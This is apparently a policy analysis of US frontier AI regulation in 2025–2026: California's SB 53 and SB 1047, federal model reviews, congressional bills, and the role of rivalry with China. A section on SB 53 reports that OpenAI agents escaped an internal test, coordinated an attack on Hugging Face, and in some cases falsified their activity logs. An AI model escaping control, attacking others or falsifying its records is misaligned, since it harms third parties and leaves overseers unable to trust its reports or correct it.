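Both California bills stated that they would yield to federal law, so Congress could override a state's rules without changing the state's statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that heavy regulation would help China win the race. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

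Almost all the senators voted to let states keep regulating AI, even though they had every reason to worry about Beijing. This is unusually clear evidence that an appeal to China does not always succeed. But many of them were thinking of laws that protect children, consumers and musicians, so the vote is only weak evidence of support for a pacing rule.

After the vote, Frazier and Thierer wrote in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly rules in a few Democratic states would hobble America's effort to lead AI development. Frazier also cited an article on how America could lose the AI arms race to China in his testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. In September the Federal Communications Commission began to examine whether it could override state AI laws itself, and 24 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta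 Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. The order could not repeal state laws, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Illinois passed its own AI law the following year.

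In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws, this time in a legislative framework. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because the work crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. China figured less directly in this argument than in the fight over the moratorium. CSIS attributes the federal government's opposition to a concern that overregulation would discourage AI development, which would be a reason to oppose state laws even without a foreign rival.

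By June, part of the industry wanted the state rules adopted nationally. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's plan to write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then stop states from regulating on their own. Companies that can accept today's disclosure duties have good reason to make them the national maximum before any state passes something stricter.

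### SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

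The text of SB 53 largely explains why. It requires a company to report when access to a model's parameters or a loss of control leads to death or injury, or when a catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and did not occur in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception for tests may not have applied, but the state would still have had to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

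Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether a break-in at one company made mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely. The report would have come too late to stop the attack, but it might have prompted the state to act before later ones.

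The missing audit requirement may matter more. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the attack. They agreed to study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May, and not to judge the company's response. SB 1047 would have required an auditor with access to unredacted material and prevented the company from narrowing the audit in this way. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

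California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry into the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, but it doesn't establish that the company broke SB 53.

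Compliance with SB 53 is hard to judge from outside. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that the law offered no systematic way to check it, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of reported incidents, but these may contain little if the thresholds stay as they are.

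### What stopped the stricter rules

Fear of falling behind China is a poor explanation for the veto of SB 1047. The bill did not limit the speed of development or require companies to get official approval before they started training. It could have delayed a model that failed its safety assessment, but Newsom did not object that such a delay would benefit China. Those who think rivalry between states prevents domestic restraint can fairly answer that a governor is not responsible for national security in the way a president is. The passage of laws that only require disclosure does not count against their view either.

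The commercial view fits the record better. In both states the ban on risky releases disappeared and penalties shrank, and in California the industry became friendlier as the costly duties were removed. Companies did not necessarily capture either governor, since a politician may want jobs and tax revenue for the state and sincerely believe that a stricter bill would drive them away. Companies can also threaten to leave California more credibly than they can threaten to leave the United States, because a company can move to Texas without losing access to the American market, its chips or most of its investors. The same rule would therefore probably meet less resistance in Congress than the failure of a strict state bill suggests.

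The year after SB 53 became law offers modest support for Scott Alexander's claim that America can adopt safety rules without losing its lead. Ziosi notes that AI made striking advances during that year, though a law that mostly requires paperwork was unlikely to prevent them.

Wiener now shares some of Koonin's doubt about what a single government can control. In September he joined other legislators in calling for frontier developers to slow down, but he did not support a full pause. He told Mission Local that people everywhere can already download and alter countless AI models, many of them from overseas. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company California could regulate, and no foreign developer prevented the state from requiring an audit.

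After the attack, Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI and wants a national AI safety institute to do it.

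## Federal action on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Khanna wants the federal government to regulate AI. Donald Trump repealed its main AI rules on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he rescinded President Biden's AI order. For the next fifteen months, his administration dealt with AI safety laws mainly by trying to override those of the states. But by the summer of 2026 it was asking American companies to hold back their best models. Fear of China led federal officials both to refuse some kinds of restraint and to impose one.

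### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model better than any before it at breaking into computer systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a shift among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier developers that let CAISI test their models before release. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had left out other frontier developers and did not provide for a public account of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

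The order that Trump postponed in May, citing America's lead over China, would have extended this arrangement. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House called off the 21 May signing about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly raised industry worries that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American development and give China the lead. One source explained the postponement by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

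The objection about China has some force even though the leaked draft described participation as voluntary. The draft allowed for 90 days of government access before release, more than a third of the eight months by which CAISI thought America was ahead. Developers could have kept training during that time, but a company that took part would have released its model later than one that did not. Frazier and Rozenshtein also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials would have had about six models under review at any time with a 90-day window, and two with a 30-day window.

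Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Lawfare noted that it had a shorter window, which is the concession one would expect if delay had been a real worry. The Federal Register published the final text as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the government's own computer defences. Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The public would get the model later still, so the total wait could exceed 30 days.

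The same section bars using the order to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined coverage narrowly, or the review was too short. Because coverage depends on a test of hacking ability, the review would also exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could help make a biological weapon or automate AI research.

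### How a voluntary review came to bind companies

On 26 May Frazier and Rozenshtein described voluntary review as the furthest this administration's AI policy would go. Events proved them wrong seventeen days later. Their other prediction, that a White House without a settled process would overreach when a threat arrived, was much more accurate.

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, Mythos and Fable, was an export control. It barred all foreign nationals from access, including those employed by Anthropic, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model, but only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for the limit and knew who was taking part. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials towards general release. On 8 July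 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. Conner heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. In his view, these steps together create a licensing system, though none does alone, and Congress never explicitly authorised it. He considers the reviews voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

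The White House denies that it licenses anything. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the administration says the order's provisions are voluntary, and it said on 7 July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release. Axios added that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

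Both accounts can be accurate. A government that asks a company to wait, and later stops asking, has not formally approved anything, but the company may still have had little choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 1 by skipping the review and reaching customers earlier, and would lose 20 from an order like Anthropic's. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of such an order, its expected loss is 2, which is more than the gain, so it takes part in the review. A company on better terms with the president might put the chance at one in a hundred. Its expected loss would then be only 0.2, so it would skip the review.

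A public licensing law would set the same conditions for both companies, and each would know that the other had to wait too. The administration has made this hard to know. It finished its framework for the reviews in early August, then told a handful of firms at a meeting that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that firms not at the meeting might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. The White House did not answer Semafor's request to explain the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had earlier argued against costly state rules, also called the result de facto licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

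Conner worries that an administration could use these secret reviews to reward its friends. It could give one political party early access before an election, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested. He still thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

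These reviews complicate the view that rivalry is the main obstacle to restraint. They began while the rivalry was at full strength, and the harshest step, the June order, was possible only because the law treats access by foreigners as a danger. If relations with China improved, a president would have less reason to withhold a model from foreigners and would find it harder to justify. Rivalry can therefore give a government both a reason and a legal means to control companies. The control was narrow, however. OpenAI's limited preview lasted about twelve days, and nothing stopped either company from training its next model.

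### The September call and the replies

The four views came closest to a direct test in September 2026. If companies' resistance were the main obstacle to slowing AI, a government should find it easier to act once the leading companies had asked to slow down.

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace and a federal antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down. None of the three asked Congress for a moratorium. A week before these statements, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

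Trump answered on 13 September, telling reporters that America led China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he also called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's description of its reviews as voluntary.

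House Speaker Mike Johnson said two days later that the companies could police themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. But he said Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". This is the clearest statement by a senior lawmaker that rivalry rules out a strict law.

Johnson's reasoning isn't fully consistent. If slower development would lose the United States its lead, it would do so whether companies slowed down voluntarily or under a law. He could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as China gains on them, whereas Congress might take months to repeal a moratorium. That is a fair argument for a flexible law, such as one with a clause that suspends it when the lead shrinks, but a weaker argument for having no law.

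Trump's reasons are even harder to separate. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would have little reason to restrain companies even if China gave up AI altogether. Trump also said later that month that America was "leading by a lot". On Amodei's account, a large lead would allow a country to slow down, but Trump treated it as something to protect.

The companies were also divided. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down concerns about runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. So commercial opposition remained despite the September call. But in that call three of the leading developers asked for a slower pace and did not persuade the president, which counts against the simplest version of the commercial view, that the government does whatever the leading AI companies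 want.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, drew a different conclusion from the same appeals. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring them at every company. Such a law would address the problem of careful companies losing ground to careless ones, which neither self-policing nor an antitrust waiver would do.

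### What the September accord binds

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Trump said afterwards that he and the industry's leaders had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology. The executives also agreed to do more for communities near their data centres, such as supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. Kinnard's report, published the same day, mentions neither an antitrust waiver nor a common limit on speed.

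Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" and promised never to stifle AI's growth. He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. They can prosecute crimes committed with AI, but that is different from checking a model before anyone uses it.

The White House's SI Force later set the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The SI Force is the accord's task force, named after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Companies have only promised to meet the deadline, so missing it would not break the law. An auditor who found a dangerous model could not prevent its release, and a company may try to limit what its auditor sees, as OpenAI did when it agreed terms with METR after the Hugging Face attack.

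The accord could still help restrain racing if the audits convinced each developer that the others were completing their tests. Companies would need to learn something about each other's results for this to work. The June order against Anthropic may also make companies reluctant to disappoint the White House. But the president, who could punish a company for breaking the accord, has promised not to limit AI development, so he seems unlikely to use this pressure to slow anyone down.

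### The proposals before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had gone much further than the White House, with proposals covering almost the whole range from disclosure to a pause. The table also includes the draft Anthropic circulated in October. The FRONTIER entry describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, which differs from the July bill.

| Proposal | Backers | Place on the scale | Power to stop a model |
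|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Disclosure and outside audits | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Disclosure and outside audits | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| AI kill-switch bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Emergency shutdown of single models | Department of Homeland Security |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Licensing | No release without approval |
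| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Licensing and a pacing rule | Commerce secretary may block a release or order a halt |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Pause | The ban itself |

The order is approximate. The kill-switch bill, for example, would give the government a severe power but impose little on a company whose models caused no trouble.

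Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have scaled developers' duties to their size. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), which summarizes the July version, shows how it would have closed gaps in California's SB 53. Its definition of a critical safety incident covered any theft of a model's parameters and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have licensed the outside evaluators. Trahan's revision keeps outside evaluators and adds no binding federal safety standards, so it remains the mildest of the three main bills in Congress even though it includes the power to block a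 model.

The kill-switch bill appeared the same day, in response to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models and require developers to make sure their most powerful models could be switched off. The Republican senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill on 16 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. This power could limit the damage from an accident, but a company would still gain by hurrying as long as nothing went visibly wrong.

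Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's present practice into law, though independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would let CAISI require limits on growth in capabilities and a set level of human oversight. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, so a developer that rushed would have to pay for some of the resulting harm even if no regulator noticed the danger in time.

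The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce secretary order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the next Congress passed the bill on its first day in January 2027 and the president signed it immediately, those measures would begin in July 2028. FRONTIER's July version gave officials 180 days for each of its three main sets of regulations, so on the same impossibly fast schedule they would have been ready by July 2027. An 18-month delay is more than twice CAISI's estimate of the American lead, and companies could train several generations of models in that time.

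Anthropic's draft bill is the hardest to classify, because the government may rarely be able to use the power it grants to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

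Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators would certify themselves and might compete to offer the least troublesome audit. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

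In June Amodei had asked for a government power to block releases, modelled on aircraft regulation. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals Anthropic had been making since then, but an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without a judge's approval. Hashim suspects that Anthropic's business interests won out, and also thinks the company was trying to protect itself from an executive branch that had already singled it out. The second explanation deserves some weight because Conner, who has no model to sell, also wants court review, but it doesn't explain why the court should weigh only the harm from acting. After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

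### Why the bills have not moved

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and China is only one of the reasons lawmakers give. In mid-September, Roll Call asked senior senators about the prospects for legislation. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, mentioned the short timetable and other priorities. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wondered whether the parties could agree. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress made some of them law. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its lunch that day.

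Johnson's remark about China still matters more than another member's would, because the Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. But Johnson was objecting to a moratorium, and one of the stalled bills would have required only transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Fear of losing to China is a poor reason to hold up such a bill, and general opposition to regulation or a crowded calendar explains the delay better.

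Lawmakers also disagree about which part of the government should be in charge. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI all rely on the Commerce Department. A bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and the House kill-switch bill gives its main power to Homeland Security. Different committees oversee these departments, and each has reason to want to oversee the new regulator itself. Trahan prefers Commerce to leaving AI safety inside the national security agencies because the public could see Commerce's work. Donald Beyer and the other lawmakers writing the SAFE AI Act were still consulting the relevant committees when they published their outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

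Preemption has probably done more damage. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft preceding FRONTIER then proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. FRONTIER may have lost some Republican support because of the change, since Obernolte, who led the original bill, had not formally joined the revised one. This dispute is over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, and it would continue if the rivalry with China ended.

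*The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, was introduced in the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and Schiff introduced MONITOR only a month before that date. He and the other sponsors are preparing for the next Congress.

Democrats will control that Congress, but Trump can veto what it passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Supporters of a bill would therefore need many Republican votes, unless the president changed his mind, as he did after Mythos about reviewing models. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the House kill-switch bill, has urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. So far the only bill with a pacing rule has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

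## Whether easing tension with China makes American rules more likely

If rivalry with China keeps Republicans from voting for strict AI rules, more of them should vote for such rules as tension eases. Autumn 2026 offers an early test, since Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September and again in November. The bills before Congress became stricter over the same months.

### What the two governments agreed

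After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that neither side had signed anything by the time Xi was preparing his return visit.

On 24 September, before the main talks in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". That phrase doesn't commit China to anything specific, but it isn't a call to leave AI as it is.

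The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts, which match closely. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other.

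Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November, almost seven weeks after the two governments announced the incident channel. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how alerts would work.

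Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

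Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even if both armies keep to it, the agreement would not slow AI companies down.

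### A thaw without limits

Political tension between the United States and China has eased, but only partly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug at the aircraft steps and a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. This does not resemble a verified agreement on the speed of AI development, and China has not fallen too far behind to count as a rival.

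Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent praised the military agreement but told CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The autumn is therefore a weak test of what would happen if the rivalry ended, but a fairer test of whether a partial easing of tension makes mild rules more likely. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to fine companies that rush, a fine became worthwhile before the fear of China disappeared, and milder rules required a smaller drop in that fear. The thaw that autumn should at least have made a federal disclosure law more likely, but Congress did not pass one.

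### The order of events

| 2026 | Relations with China | Rules for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump visits Beijing; China announces a dialogue on AI | Trump postpones an order on voluntary reviews, citing America's lead |
| July | | Members of the House propose the FRONTIER Act and the kill-switch bill |
| Mid-September | | Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson cite China against a slowdown |
| Late September | Xi visits Washington; dialogue and incident channel announced | Trump and company heads sign a voluntary accord |
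| November | New chip limits, then the Shenzhen meeting | Republicans lose the midterms; sponsors outline the SAFE AI Act |
| 3 December | | Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act |

Schiff's licensing bill came two weeks after Shenzhen, as the last two rows show, but the thaw may not be the reason for it. The kill-switch bill is also severe, and it came two months before Xi's visit.

Sponsors gave mostly domestic reasons. The kill-switch bill was a response to the attack by OpenAI's agents, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind it, spoke of voters' worries. When Schiff argued for mandatory monitors in September, he started from the companies' own appeals for a slower pace.

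The officials closest to the talks did not treat them as a reason for domestic rules either. In May, Trump called off the signing of the order on voluntary reviews two days after Beijing announced that the governments would talk. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

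If the thaw had removed an obstacle to regulation, the people most likely to change their position were those who had objected because of China, above all Trump and Johnson. Neither endorsed a binding limit on AI development. Friendlier relations may have made it a little politically safer for Celeste Maloy to become the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, but there is no evidence that they did.

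### Misconduct, elections and public opinion

The behaviour of AI agents over the summer explains more, and it came before the first of the stronger bills. Chatham House expects durable international rules on AI to emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing clearly hurts politicians more than acting. Something similar may be true within one country. The attack on Hugging Face apparently alarmed legislators enough to introduce bills, but not enough to pass them.

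The approaching midterms might explain the bills that members proposed in July, although the results cannot. Seven weeks before the vote, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described growing pressure on lawmakers as public opinion of AI and data centres worsened. The results explain the date of the MONITOR Act better than Shenzhen does, since they gave Schiff's party control of the next Congress.

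Public opinion is harder to use as an explanation because polls already showed large majorities for safety rules in 2025. Voters probably cared more about the issue in 2026, and the agents' misconduct may have been one reason. These causes overlap too much to separate, but each fits the dates or the sponsors' stated reasons better than the thaw with China does.

### How fear of China can produce rules

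Fear of China may block regulation, but in 2026 it also produced some. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the government's May testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change from avoiding guardrails in order to beat China. CAISI director Chris Fall justified the agreements by the need to understand what frontier AI means for national security.

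Security also shaped the June order on voluntary reviews. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, the order gave deadlines to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the main cyber defence agency, but no role to CAISI, which had tested models for safety since the Biden administration. Garekar reports that the separate export control order against Anthropic that month arose from a fear that users could get round its models' safeguards against hacking.

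A government can want controls on AI companies even if it has no hope of cooperating with its rivals. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that America has a security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development. If that interest depends partly on fear of China, easing tension would weaken it.

To extend the earlier example, let *R* be what a government expects to lose if China overtakes America or turns American models against it. A rule may raise the chance of that loss by *d*, because it slows American companies, and lower it by *s*, because it prevents theft or misuse. If the rule's net benefit at home is *h*, its total value is *h* + (*s* − *d*)*R*. The numbers below are invented.

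| Rule | *h* | *s* | *d* | Value if *R* = 20 | Value if *R* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing rule | 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1 | 2.75 |
| Security review | −1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.5 |

The security review has a negative *h* because this government thinks the cost to companies outweighs any benefit at home. While the government fears China, it reviews models but does not pace their development. Once the fear subsides, it paces development but does not review models. Easing tension therefore makes rules that mostly slow companies down more likely, and rules that mostly keep technology away from an adversary less likely.

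As in the earlier example, a government that valued the pacing rule's domestic benefits at only 1 would still reject the rule after tensions eased, because its net value would be −0.25.

Easing tension with China would not remove the whole case for security reviews, either. Criminals also break into hospitals and banks, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without help from any foreign government.

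### Nuclear power and satellites

The United States has faced a similar situation before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and nearly every plant that could produce it. Information about nuclear weapons and nuclear power became secret as soon as anyone produced it, and anyone who passed it on to harm the country could face the death penalty. Congress had tightened the secrecy provisions after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. The law made a private nuclear power industry impossible.

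The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors and gave them access to much of the secret information. The main reasons for the change were that secrecy protected less after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and that American officials now worried about losing a race to supply the world with nuclear electricity. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that countries short of power might turn to the Soviet Union if the Soviets won the race. Relations with Moscow had improved slightly after Stalin's death that year, but this mattered less.

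The same rivalry thus led the government to tighten its control of industry in 1946 and loosen it in 1954. Much depended on whether the government expected to gain more by withholding the technology or by spreading it. The current administration is pursuing both aims with AI. In June it used export controls to keep Anthropic's best models from foreigners, but it also wants American chips and software to become the world's standard.

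The 1954 act was lenient only compared with the 1946 law it replaced. A company still needed a federal licence to build a reactor and another to run it, which is stricter than any American law on frontier AI. But the comparison with AI overstates the government's power in one respect. In 1946 the government had built the whole nuclear industry itself, so no wealthy companies stood to lose an existing business.

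Commercial satellites are a better match on that point. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of their export to the Commerce Department, which was more sympathetic to industry. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, then came under investigation for advice they had given Chinese engineers after failed rocket launches. In 1998 Congress voted to treat satellites as weapons again for export purposes, although manufacturers complained that they would lose foreign customers. Congress first let the president relax that treatment in a defence act signed in January 2013, which kept the ban on exports to China.

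Fear of China can lead the United States to regulate a profitable industry over its objections. But the satellite rules restricted who could buy the product and learn how it worked, while leaving companies free to improve it as quickly as they could. A similar fear about AI would more naturally lead to export bans and security checks than to limits on the pace of development.

### What would separate the two effects

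Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they may extend the trade truce. Suppose relations then improve through 2027 with no serious new AI accident. If Republicans who used to cite China as a reason not to regulate begin to support licensing or a pacing rule, fear of China was holding those rules back. If the administration instead lets its model reviews lapse and stops using export law against American developers, the same fear was keeping those controls in place. Both changes could happen, because they concern different rules. If neither happens, domestic politics matters more than relations with China.

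A breakdown in relations would be just as informative. The government might then make its security reviews compulsory while support for pacing fell away.

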